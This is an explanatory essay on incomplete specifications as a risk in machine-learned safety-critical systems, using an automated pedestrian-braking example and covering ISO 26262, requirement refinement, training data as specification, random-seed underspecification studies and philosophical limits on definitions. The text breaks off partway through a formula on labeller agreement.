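# Incomplete specification as a source of risk in machine-learned systems

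## What a specification is and what safety engineering asks of it

A specification states what a system must do in the situations its makers intend it for. Engineers write it before anyone accepts the system for use, so that they can check the finished product against it. A machine-learned system, however, gets its behaviour from examples, and often no document covers everything people expect of it. The specification gap is the part of the intended behaviour that neither the written requirements nor the examples determine, and safety researchers count it among the sources of risk in such systems.

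An automated emergency-braking system might use a camera to monitor the road ahead and brake when a pedestrian is in the way and the driver does nothing. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) divides such a system into two components. The braking controller is ordinary software with fixed rules, such as braking when a pedestrian is within a set distance. The pedestrian detector is a machine-learned model whose performance can vary with people's size and clothing, the light and the weather. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents a working example called SMIRK, and this documentation gives an idea of how much safety engineers expect to be written down. It includes safety requirements for the whole system, a description of the operating environment (everything outside the system that affects it or that it affects in use), separate safety requirements for the learned component, requirements on the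 data, and a set of operational scenarios.

A machine-learned model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. To make a pedestrian detector, developers collect training data, in this case camera pictures in which people have marked every pedestrian. A training program runs the pictures through the function, compares the output with the marks, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes rules for recognizing pedestrians, such as rules about legs or heads. The developers then measure the detector's performance on test data, which are marked pictures they kept out of training. The test score estimates how well the detector will do on further pictures of the same kind, so if the test pictures contain no snow, the score doesn't measure how well the detector works in snow.

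### From a hazard down to the code

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, covers harm from malfunctions. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reviewed its software part requirement by requirement. Work under the standard starts from hazards, which are states or events that could lead to a crash. For the braking system, one hazard is a sudden stop when the road ahead is empty and a lorry is close behind. Engineers rate the risk of each hazard on a scale from A (lowest) to D, and the rating determines how rigorous the rest of the work must be. They then write a safety goal for the hazard, such as that the car must not brake hard without cause. They cannot program that goal directly, so they refine it in steps. A functional requirement might be that the car brake hard only for an obstacle on a collision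 course. A technical requirement under it might be that the detector confirm the obstacle in several successive images, and a software requirement under that might be that the controller discard any detection that appears in only one image.

Engineers draw the process as a V, with requirements refined into code down the left arm and tests running up the right arm, from single units to the whole vehicle. Verification checks each step against the one above it, including whether the technical requirement delivers the functional one and whether the code meets the software requirement. Validation is the check against what people need. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) defines it as establishing that the specification captures the goals and intentions of the system's stakeholders.

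A braking system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose every document covers only adults on foot, but many children ride scooters in the town where the car drives. Finding that omission requires someone who knows the streets, because comparing the documents with each other will never expose it. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, describes validation as highly dependent on knowledge of the field in which people will use the system.

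The process ends with a safety case, a written argument that links the finished software back through requirements and goals to the hazards. Salay and Czarnecki point out that this argument depends on an assumption made in the left arm of the V, namely that engineers have specified each component's safety requirements completely. If some behaviour of the detector corresponds to no requirement, nobody can trace it to a hazard, and the safety case is incomplete. They note that the same assumption applies in aerospace, and they do not accept a training set as a substitute for the missing specification.

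They also tried to quantify how much verification and testing depend on a specification. ISO 26262 recommends 83 software methods. They assessed which of the verification and testing methods would remain usable without a specification, giving double weight to those the standard highly recommends and averaging over the four risk levels. Even if engineers could read the component's inner workings, the weighted share of usable methods was 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. With a specification but an unreadable component, it was 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they count methods rather than accidents avoided and rely on the standard's own degrees of recommendation. Still, they suggest that verification and testing both depend heavily on a specification, and that a readable component does not fully make up for the lack of one.

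### World, specification, requirement

A complete document would not be enough by itself, because the same software can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, worked out in the 1990s how the pieces fit together. They had been puzzled, as Zave recalls, by what it even means to refine a requirement, and felt that they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood it. Their scheme has three parts:

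- R, the requirement: what people want to be true in the world once the system is running.
- W, the assumptions about the world: what is true there whatever the system does.
- S, the specification: what the machine must do at the points where it touches the world.

The three must stand in the relation

W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from W and S together. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E for environment where others write W, and he insists that the deduction must go through with no further knowledge of the environment. Anything the argument needs has to be on the page.

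S has to confine itself to events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings, such as a signal arriving or a motor switching on. R usually concerns things further off. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, show the difference with a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. But the controlling computer has no signal for an entry. It registers only coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can only lock and unlock. Two facts about the mechanism close the distance: every entry needs its own push first, and nobody can push a locked barrier. So entries can never outnumber pushes, and if the computer locks the barrier whenever a further push would take pushes above coins, then

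entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

and the zoo has what it wanted. If visitors can climb over the barrier, the computer will go on meeting its specification while the zoo loses money.

The same method applies to the braking controller, here with invented round figures. R is the requirement that the car does not strike a pedestrian at speeds up to 50 km/h. W consists of three assumptions: the detector signals at once whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path, pedestrians enter the path at least 20 metres ahead, and full braking slows the car by at least 7 metres per second each second. S is the specification that the controller applies full braking within 0.2 seconds whenever the detector signals a pedestrian at 20 metres or less. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres each second, so it travels 2.8 metres before the brakes act and another 13.8 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration)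 while they act, stopping after 16.6 metres. R therefore follows, at least if nobody runs towards the car, an assumption that also belongs in W.

Any of the three can be incomplete. R, for example, does not require the car to avoid braking without cause. Under W, the detector signals whenever a pedestrian is present, but not necessarily only then, so frequent false alarms are consistent with everything written above. The deduction is valid, yet the car can brake on a false alarm and be hit by the lorry behind. Logic cannot reveal an omission of this kind, because the missing requirement appears nowhere in the argument.

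W may be false. On snow, for example, the brakes might manage only 3 metres per second squared, and the car would need about 35 metres to stop. The controller then satisfies S, but the car still hits the pedestrian. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, because the designers assume this means the driver has pressed the accelerator to move off. On a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so the brake can release when the driver doesn't intend to move. The paper also cites an incident in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. It might have come from an unstated assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which can be false when the runway is covered by a film of water.

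Makers of automated vehicles set part of W by stating an operational design domain, the conditions of road, weather and speed for which they designed the system. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) observe that most systems under consideration for deployment depend on such limits to keep the specification manageable. A domain that excludes snow lets the specification assume there is none, but the vehicle may still encounter it. The behaviour of other road users is harder to limit, and Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that when people violate assumptions about it, the safety of the whole system comes into question.

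Finally, S may be too weak. Without the 0.2-second limit, a controller that waits a full second before braking would satisfy S, and the car would need 27.7 metres to stop. R is still what people want and W is still true, but R no longer follows from W and S. A verifier who checks the deduction should notice this.

All of this treats the detector as part of the world, which is reasonable for the people who write the controller. Jackson stresses that the boundary is relative, since the machine is whatever somebody has to construct and the environment is whatever that person can take as given. For the team that builds the detector, the boundary moves outward to the camera. Their machine then shares a grid of brightness values with the world, and S would have to state which grids call for a signal. It would have to do so without the word "pedestrian", which belongs to R and W. Salay and Czarnecki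 ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and they doubt that anyone can state it completely. The people who write the controller assume that the detector signals whenever a pedestrian is there, but making that true is the detector team's entire problem, and it is still unspecified.

### Four things that can be wrong

People say "the specification was at fault" about quite different situations. Jackson distinguishes plain programming errors (his example is the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine) from disasters in which the software may well have met its specification. In those disasters, somebody failed to identify the true requirements, expressed them obscurely, or reasoned from false ideas about the environment.

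A specification is incomplete if it has no statement for the case at hand, as when the braking requirements cover people crossing the road but not a person lying on it. Engineers can check a narrower kind of completeness from the document alone. Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, Robustness, and Safety in Real-Time Software Requirements Specification*, call a set of requirements internally complete if it is closed with respect to the questions and inferences that its own contents raise. For example, if the document mentions a signal from the detector, engineers can ask what the controller should do when the signal stops. But a document that never mentions people lying in the road raises no question about them, so it can be internally complete and still omit them.

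A wrong specification, unlike an incomplete one, covers the case but demands the wrong thing. If S had the brakes come on at 10 metres instead of 20, every engineer on the project could read the number, do the arithmetic and correct it. Wrong specifications are generally the more tractable problem because the error is in a written sentence that someone can find.

A specification is ambiguous when careful readers can interpret its wording differently. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of the British Highway Code, which tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Human learners spend much of their training on what this means in practice. Jackson notes that even "flight" is ambiguous, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. Similarly, "pedestrian" might include a person wheeling a bicycle, a person in a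 wheelchair or a child on somebody's shoulders, and two people labelling the training images may well decide differently.

Lastly, a machine can fail to meet a specification that is complete and clear. For example, the specification might require a detector to find 99.9% of people within 20 metres under stated conditions, and the detector might find only 97%.

With a learned detector, this last fault is hard to distinguish from incompleteness. Suppose the detector misses a man in a dark raincoat at night. If we treat "detect pedestrians" as the specification, it was complete but the detector didn't meet it. If we instead treat those words as a statement of R, which nobody turned into an S about images, the miss results from incompleteness. Both descriptions fit the accident, but they call for different engineering work.

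They also lead to different accounts of where the risk comes from. One can treat the gap as a source of risk in its own right, or as only a consequence of complex tasks and operating environments, passing on risk that was already there.

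## How training data takes the place of a written specification

To choose between these two accounts, we need to know when the gap arises, and much of it arises while developers build the learned component. Kroll and Berzins call the specification of such a component "inductively defined". The developers choose a data set and a training objective, which together take the place of the written specification used for ordinary software. For the pedestrian detector, they do this in several steps, each of which fixes part of the behaviour and leaves part unspecified.

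### From a concept to a function

The detector is a function that takes a picture and returns yes or no. Let f be the function people want, which gives the right answer for every picture the camera could deliver. Nobody can write f down, but people can usually say what f should return for a picture they are shown, and the method depends on this ability.

The developers start from the concept "pedestrian", which settles the easy cases and leaves the borderline ones open. They then collect pictures and have people label them. Kroll and Berzins list decisions that this step involves: what information to gather and with which sensor, how to define the categories, what to do about missing values, who produces the labels, and how soon the data will be out of date. A team that records only by day has made a decision about how the detector will behave at night, perhaps without noticing. If the labellers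 agree, a label fixes the answer for one picture but not for any other, even one taken a tenth of a second later. Any generalisation from one picture to another has to come from the remaining steps.

One of these is the choice of a loss function, a formula that turns the detector's errors into a number for the training program to reduce. For a candidate function h and n labelled pictures, it is usually an average:

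L(h) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the label and the output. The penalties determine how much worse one kind of error counts than another. Suppose the detector estimates a probability p that a pedestrian is present. If a miss and a false alarm carry the same penalty, it should signal when p is above one half. If the penalty for a miss is ten times as large, staying silent has an expected penalty of 10p and signalling has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so it should signal when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A safety engineer would want that ratio written in a requirement, with a reason for it, but in a learned system it may be a default setting in the training code. The loss is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and it contains no term for pictures outside the collection.

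The developers also choose a model family, the set of functions that the training program can reach by adjusting numbers. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. These networks suit tasks in which an object should keep its classification when it moves across the image. Choosing this family therefore supplies a general rule that no finite collection of images contains. It also excludes many functions, possibly including f.

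Finally, the developers choose a training algorithm to search the family. It starts from random numbers, goes through the pictures in a random order and stops when the loss is low enough or the time is up. A large family usually contains a great many functions with nearly the same low loss, and the algorithm returns one of them without anyone having chosen it over the others.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, divides the error of a learned function into three parts. Optimisation error is the gap between the function the algorithm found and the best one it could have found with the same data. Estimation error is the gap between that best available function and the best one in the family of functions being considered, and it arises because the data are only a sample. Approximation error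 is the gap between the best function in the family and the target function f.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the total error as a sum over all possible inputs:

error(h) = Σ [h(x) ≠ f(x)] × p(x)

The bracket is 1 when h gives the wrong answer and 0 when it gives the right one, and p(x) is the probability of meeting input x in use. This sum equals the probability of failure on a random demand, a measure that safety standards already use. The formula is exact, but it contains f and p, which the developers don't have. They have only a sample of pictures and people's answers for that sample.

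### How much 900 examples leave open

In a small example, we can count what the data don't determine. Suppose an earlier stage of the system reduces each object on the road to ten yes/no features, such as whether it is lying flat, dark or motionless, and whether snow is falling. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. Suppose people have labelled 900 of them, all correctly. Real training data cover a far smaller share of the possible inputs, since even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

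The labels leave 124 inputs free. Each could be a yes or a no, so the number of functions that agree with every label is

2¹²⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁷

All of these functions fit the data perfectly, yet one returns no for all 124 unlabelled inputs and another returns yes for all of them. Holding back some of the 900 labelled inputs for a test would not distinguish the functions, because they agree on all 900.

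It matters which inputs are free. Of the 1,024 inputs, 128 describe something flat, dark and motionless, because fixing those three features leaves seven others to vary. If people had labelled all the other inputs but only four of these, the 124 free inputs would include a person lying on the road at night. The data would cover 88% of all inputs but leave almost all of one dangerous situation undecided.

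A learner, meaning a model family together with a training algorithm, still returns a single function. Its built-in preferences, which researchers call its inductive bias, determine which one. One simple learner copies the answer from the most similar labelled input, which for a person lying on a dark road might be a bin bag. Another is limited to functions that depend on at most three of the ten features. There are 120 ways to pick three features and 256 yes/no functions of any three, so this family has at most 30,720 members. At most one of them agrees with all 900 labels in the example. The gap seems closed because of an assumption that three features are enough, not because of evidence. If the right answer depends on a fourth feature, the family does not contain f.

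### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved a result about such preferences, the no-free-lunch theorem, which people often cite in support of more than it shows. According to the theorem, every learner has the same expected error on inputs outside its training set when we average over all possible target functions with equal weight.

In the ten-feature case, half of the 2¹²⁴ remaining functions return yes for any given free input and half return no, so whichever answer a learner gives agrees with half of them. Averaged over those functions, any learner therefore gets 62 of the 124 free inputs right, whether it is a sophisticated neural network or a coin flip.

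The theorem means that no learner can work from the data alone. If one learner does better than another on new inputs, that is because its preferences suit the problem better. This is another reason why no purely technical improvement in learning can remove the need for assumptions.

The theorem does not show that learned systems must fail on new inputs. Its equal weighting includes an enormous number of functions in which the right answer flips haphazardly from one input to the next, and nobody believes the concept of a pedestrian works like that, since a person who moves slightly to the left is still a person. Where the world has such regularities, a learner that favours smooth or simple functions can do very well, and modern image classifiers do. The theorem also can't be used to work out which preferences suit a given road. For a safety engineer, the match between the learner's preferences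 and the world is therefore an assumption about the world. It belongs in W in Jackson and Zave's scheme, but nobody knows how to write it there in a form that another engineer could check.

### Retraining with only the random seed changed

The count covers functions that could exist, and a sceptic might reply that real training finds only the sensible ones. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) tested this on systems of the kind then in use, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They define a pipeline as the full procedure that developers follow to train and validate a model, and call it underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. The term describes the training procedure, so a project with an excellent requirements document can still have an underspecified pipeline.

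"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" introduces underspecification with a model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for an average of D days. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of cases grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. With invented figures, β = 0.4 and D = 5 give growth of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.3 and D = 10, so the two early curves are practically identical. In the standard equations, however, the share of the population infected at the peak depends on the product βD, and is about 15% in the first case and 30% in the second. A forecaster who tests the two models on held-out data from the first weeks will find no reason to prefer either.

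For neural networks, they trained the same model on the same data many times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting values and the order of the examples. They then compared the resulting models, first on ordinary test data and then on stress tests, which are data chosen to probe a particular behaviour.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes an experiment with 50 image classifiers of a common design, ResNet-50. All were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the same code and settings, and they differed only in random seed. On ordinary test pictures their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. On coarsely pixelated versions of the pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The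 fall in average accuracy is a familiar weakness of image classifiers, but the wider spread shows that the data, code and settings did not determine how accurate a classifier would be on pixelated pictures.

Classifiers with similar average accuracy can also give different answers on individual pictures. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings, the 50 classifiers had almost the same accuracy, around 26%. Yet two of them picked at random disagreed on about 51% of the pictures, compared with about 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. Some of this increase is to be expected, since models that are usually wrong can be wrong in many ways. Even so, a buyer would see different errors depending on which classifier they received.

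The second domain was language. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each version 20 times, meaning they trained it further for a particular task. In one task, the models judged how similar two sentences are. The stress test checked whether they rated a sentence about a nurse, for example, as closer to one about a woman than to one about a man, and how closely this pattern followed the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. In another task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The strength of the correlation had little to do with a model's score on the ordinary test. A developer could therefore have had a model that relied less on gender with almost no loss of accuracy, but the pipeline had no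 step that selected for one.

The same group found the effect in medicine. Models that detected diabetic eye disease equally well on the standard test differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. When the researchers altered the timing of hospital records, models that predicted kidney injury from those records responded differently depending on their random seed.

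These experiments probably understate how much the data leave undetermined. All 50 image classifiers shared one model family and one algorithm, and therefore largely the same inductive biases. Changing the seed samples only the functions that this learner tends to return, which are a very small part of all those that fit the data. Even if every seed had produced the same behaviour, the learner's biases rather than the data might have determined it, and the behaviour might still be wrong.

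### Whether larger pretrained models reduce the effect

Developers today rarely train a network from scratch. They usually adapt a large model already trained on a very broad collection of data. Even with so much more data, the adapted models in the 2020 study still differed from one another. D'Amour and colleagues took an image model called BiT, pretrained on about 300 million pictures, and fine-tuned it 30 times. Average accuracy rose to 86.2% on ordinary pictures and 55.5% on pixelated ones, and the spread across seeds on pixelated pictures fell to 0.8 points. On pictures with reduced contrast, however, the spread was 1.9 points, still about twenty times the spread on ordinary pictures. Pairs of models disagreed on about 25% of the ObjectNet pictures, half the earlier figure. All 30 models started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment could not show how much a different pretraining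 run would have changed the results.

Later work on language models has repeated the pretraining itself. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly very consistent across seeds and sizes, but a few runs were clear outliers. The outliers matter more than the consistency for a safety argument, because a company that trains its model only once does not automatically know whether that run was an outlier.

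Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined what such models agree on. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They measured how much these probabilities differ between seeds using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Early in training the models agreed because all their predictions were still close to uniform. They then converged sharply as they learned, diverged sharply, and slowly converged again. Larger models completed the last phase faster, and the smaller ones never completed it. This is the best evidence here that size helps models agree. But models converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than on rare tokens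 and words that carry content. If the pattern holds more generally, scale reduces disagreement first where data are plentiful, while safety engineers tend to worry about cases where data are scarce.

An average over training runs can hide large differences between them. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. They found that results across random seeds can be bimodal, with some runs acquiring the ability, others not, and hardly any in between. For example, if half the runs scored 90 and half scored 10, the mean of 50 would describe none of them. On their account, increasing a model's size gradually raises the probability that it acquires the ability, but does not guarantee it.

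*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports on the benefit of training a model on artificial sequences before any real text. It includes a comparison of three seeds for a model with 3 billion parameters. Average scores on a set of general language tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a spread of half a point, while the spread on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, was 1.6 points. The benefit for the general tasks was much the same with every seed. For grammar it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a team with a single run could have concluded either that the method helps or that it harms.

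Larger pretrained models seem to reduce the variation between random seeds more on common material than on narrow or rare behaviour.

Three billion parameters is also small compared with the models that companies sell in 2026, and training one of those several times to compare seeds would be very expensive. Even if models trained from different seeds behaved the same way, that behaviour could still be one that nobody wanted.

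### Whether a data set is a specification

Bensalem and colleagues cite the slogan "data is the new specification" and conclude that developers need a systematic way to collect, clean, label and manage data. They also explain that machine-learned models are unlikely to reach very high reliability, partly because specifications for them are unavailable. Both statements are reasonable, but they use "specification" in different senses, which affects what an assessor has to check.

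Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot substitute for a specification. A training set is finite and is not guaranteed to represent the possible inputs, while a specification can make a claim about infinitely many cases. They add that training cannot count as verification, because the algorithm fits the model to agree with the training examples.

The ten-feature example shows how much a general statement can cover. Suppose an engineer writes that the answer must not depend on whether snow is falling. The 1,024 inputs then form 512 pairs that differ only in snow, and both members of a pair must get the same answer. The 128 flat, dark and motionless inputs make up 64 of these pairs. If the four labelled inputs belong to four different pairs, their labels settle those pairs and leave 60 free. The number of functions that fit falls from 2¹²⁴ to 2⁶⁰, which is still about 10¹⁸. The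 engineer's statement narrows the choice as much as 64 further labels would, and with real camera pictures it would cover more cases than anyone could photograph.

Salay and Czarnecki call a statement of this kind a partial specification, meaning one that may allow several outputs for a legal input, whereas a complete specification allows exactly one. They also require a specification to abstract from a large set of instances and to let a person grasp its limits by reading it. A data set of pictures does neither, so it is not a specification in their sense. Judged only by the outputs it allows, it would be a very weak partial specification, with one permitted output for each of the 900 labelled inputs and two for each of the rest.

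An assessor can ask for two documents in place of the missing complete specification. The first is the strongest partial specification the developers can write, which might include a rule about snow, or a rule that a human figure inside a shop window is not a pedestrian. The second sets requirements for the data. In it, the developers divide the possible inputs by characteristics such as light, distance and clothing, and state which combinations the data must contain. The assessor then checks that the two documents together adequately cover the input domain. The developers can also test the trained model against the written rules and monitor its outputs for violations once it is in use.

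Delseny and colleagues, by contrast, count the data set as part of the system specification because data may complement the written requirements, may in some cases be the only way to specify the intended function, and can introduce unexpected behaviour. The assessor must then hold the data set to the same standards as any written requirement, including correctness, completeness and consistency. On this view, the specification is defective if a picture is mislabelled and incomplete if a kind of picture is missing.

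Delseny and colleagues tie completeness to representativeness, meaning that the data contain the key characteristics of real situations in similar proportions. They acknowledge that nobody can demonstrate this when the distribution of real situations is unknown. An assessor can instead examine how the developers set their data quality objectives, planned the sampling and checked the plan. All of this relies on the operational design domain, and Delseny and colleagues want the model's use restricted if its developers do not fully know that domain.

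The two approaches can require different data. Salay and Czarnecki want coverage to depend on risk, with more examples of the inputs where an error would do most harm. A set weighted this way would contain many examples of people lying on the road at night, who would appear very rarely in a set with natural proportions. Developers could satisfy both approaches by keeping separate collections, for example a weighted one for training and a proportional one for estimating how often the detector fails in ordinary use. An assessor would need to know which collection supports which claim.

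Much of the disagreement is about terminology, since both groups want control over the data and written rules where people can write them. But the seed experiments count against the claim that the data set is the whole specification. If it were, all 50 image classifiers would have met it about equally well, and an assessor would have had no grounds for preferring one to another, even though they behaved differently on pixelated pictures. Delseny and colleagues do not make that claim. They want developers to identify the behaviour that training has added, assess its effect on safety, and either accept it into the specification or reject it. In 2021 they listed how to do this as an open challenge, along with the criteria for deciding when to stop.

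## Tasks that people can perform but not fully define

Part of the gap exists before anyone collects data, because it lies in R, the statement of what people want. The car must not strike a pedestrian, so someone has to define "pedestrian". A classical definition lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A first attempt might require that a pedestrian be a human being, travel on foot, and be on or beside a road.

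A woman in a wheelchair doesn't meet the second condition, so the definition needs "on foot or using a mobility aid". A child pushing a scooter along with her foot seems to be a pedestrian, but an adult riding an electric scooter at 25 km/h perhaps isn't. Adding a maximum speed of 10 km/h to the definition would separate the two, but it would also exclude a man running for a bus.

A child walking beside a road in a cardboard robot costume is a pedestrian. But the camera may record no face, hair or legs, so a definition based on what appears in a picture has to include her while excluding a stack of boxes on a trolley. Reflections pose the opposite problem, because a shop window can show every visible feature of a person where nobody is standing. Ignoring all reflections would also be wrong, because one may show somebody about to step out from behind a van.

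Engineers can easily resolve the first two cases by replacing "pedestrian" with "human being outside a vehicle", since the car shouldn't strike anybody. They then have to specify whether a bicycle is a vehicle, but that takes one sentence. So part of the gap came from a badly chosen word. The costume and the reflection are harder, because a camera records brightness values and nobody has a definition of a human being in those terms.

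### Knowing more than one can say

*The Logic of Tacit Inference*, by the philosopher Michael Polanyi (1966), gives a general account of why such definitions are hard to write. We can recognise a face we know among a million others, yet we usually can't say how. Polanyi argues that we attend to the face as a whole and rely on its features without attending to them, much as a cyclist relies on small muscular movements. He calls this tacit knowing, and argues that we can't list the features because we know them only through what they contribute to the whole.

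His experimental evidence comes from the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify the syllables. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for years and then confirmed it in 1960.

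Polanyi (1962) argues in *Tacit Knowing* that people can teach these skills to each other without fully putting them into words. Teachers in the end point at instances, and the learner has to bridge the remaining gap by his own effort. A learner who succeeds has discovered something that nobody told him. A labelled training set is a large collection of such instances and leaves the same sort of gap. Adding more features to a description doesn't remove it. The British police at the time had a file of 550 facial characteristics, from which a witness picked the eyes, lips and chin closest to those he remembered, but the resulting picture was still only one clue among others.

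Polanyi's argument is easy to overextend. A rule can exist even if the person performing the task cannot state it. Polanyi himself gives one for cycling, which is to correct a tilt by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the tilt, though he thinks the formula is useless to a beginner. A specification also has to state what a machine must achieve, but it can leave the method open. "Stay upright" is a good requirement for a bicycle-riding robot even if no cyclist can explain how to do it.

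When the task is recognising a person in an image, it is hard to separate what the task is from how people do it. A specification written in terms of brightness values cannot use the word "person", so it would have to give the rule for recognising one. People cannot fully state that rule, so the specification is incomplete.

### Words with no complete set of rules

Polanyi described rules that people cannot put into words. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of language, made the stronger claim that no complete set of rules exists for words about the physical world. He called this idea open texture and, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), introduced it in a 1945 article. Margalit's *Open Texture* restates his argument that no set of rules can determine how a word applies in all possible situations, because we cannot envisage them all.

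Waismann's example is a cat that later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. We could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and our past use of the word doesn't settle which. He described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness, so a word can be clear in every case that has come up and still have no settled application to the next one. Someone who defined "pedestrian" in 1980 had no reason to consider electric scooters. A definition written today may well not cover a humanoid robot carrying a parcel across the road.

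*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate semantic questions (what a word means) from epistemic ones (what anybody can know). Engineers need that distinction because better sensors help only with the second kind. A better sensor may show whether a dark shape at the edge of the headlights is a person, but whether a robot carrying a parcel counts as a pedestrian depends on what "pedestrian" means, which no sensor can settle.

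Open texture alone is probably a modest safety problem. Most unsettled cases are rare, and engineers can add a ruling when one turns up, although the first car to encounter it will have to act without that ruling. Far more of the gap comes from ordinary pedestrians, whom everyone can recognize but nobody can define in terms of brightness values.

### An early warning from car engineers

Engineers at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch had reached a similar conclusion by 2012, shortly after ISO 26262 came out. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues write that physical models of the vehicle are complete enough for engineers to derive a complete technical specification for anti-lock brakes and stability control. But driver assistance depends on interpreting the surroundings, for which no complete model is available.

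A model, in this sense, is the knowledge that engineers use to get from a safety goal to a specification. For example, an airbag must open in an accident, but sensors cannot measure "accident" directly, so engineers commonly replace it with acceleration above a threshold. In one court case, a pothole produced that acceleration and the airbag opened, which led to an accident even though the software had met its specification. Still, engineers can examine such a model in advance, and experience suggests that it fails to distinguish potholes from accidents only within a small range of accelerations.

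Nobody can describe all existing objects and their classes, so engineers who build object recognition systems collect samples and generalise from them. Spanfelner and colleagues call the resulting models underspecified, meaning that every input has a right answer but only some of those answers are available. They illustrate the risk with points taken from a sine curve. A straight line can fit the points well enough, but no choice of slope and height will make it follow the rest of the curve. They also note that even thousands of hours of recorded driving contain only a very small part of all possible driving situations.

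This breaks the chain of refinement that the standard relies on. Engineers can write the safety goal and often the system's safety requirements, but they cannot turn these into software requirements that would guarantee the goal. Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that only the sample data serve as a partial specification. Any program that handles the samples correctly therefore counts as correct, even if it violates the safety goal on every other input. The prescribed tests also lose much of their value. For instance, testing each unit of an untrained neural network shows that the units work as designed, but not when the car will brake.

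Salay and Czarnecki write that human categories such as "pedestrian" seem to be only partly definable by rules and to need examples as well. They add that a person who could follow how a pedestrian detector works would spot bad logic in it without a specification, because everyone is an expert on pedestrians.

Spanfelner and colleagues go further and call the weaknesses fundamental and unavoidable, regardless of advances in sensors and computing power. Their argument supports only the narrower claim that samples cannot prove a detector safe in advance. It does not establish how often a detector will be wrong, and that rate could be very low. They themselves ask only that the probability of remaining errors be acceptable. Whether a detector meets that standard has to be measured, which is itself difficult.

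### How far people agree

A requirement can set an error rate without defining the concept to be recognised. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose treating the test data as the requirements specification. Developers would state which conditions the test pictures must cover, in what proportions, and how well the model must do in each. In their example, 40% of the pictures come from fine days, where the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles. Another 30% come from fine nights, where it must recognise 85% of each.

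An assessor can check numbers like these, but they are only as reliable as people's decisions about which test pictures show pedestrians. Kuwajima and colleagues mention that if a model's answer disagrees with the label but relies on a part of the picture that looks sensible to a human, the label may be wrong.

Disagreement between labellers puts a ceiling on what any such requirement can demand. Let q(x) be the share of qualified people who would say that picture x shows a pedestrian. A detector has to give one answer, so the chance that it agrees with a randomly chosen person is at most the larger of q(x) and 1 − q(x). Over all pictures, with p(x) the probability of meeting picture x,

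agreement ≤ Σ p(x) × max(q(x), 1 − q(x))

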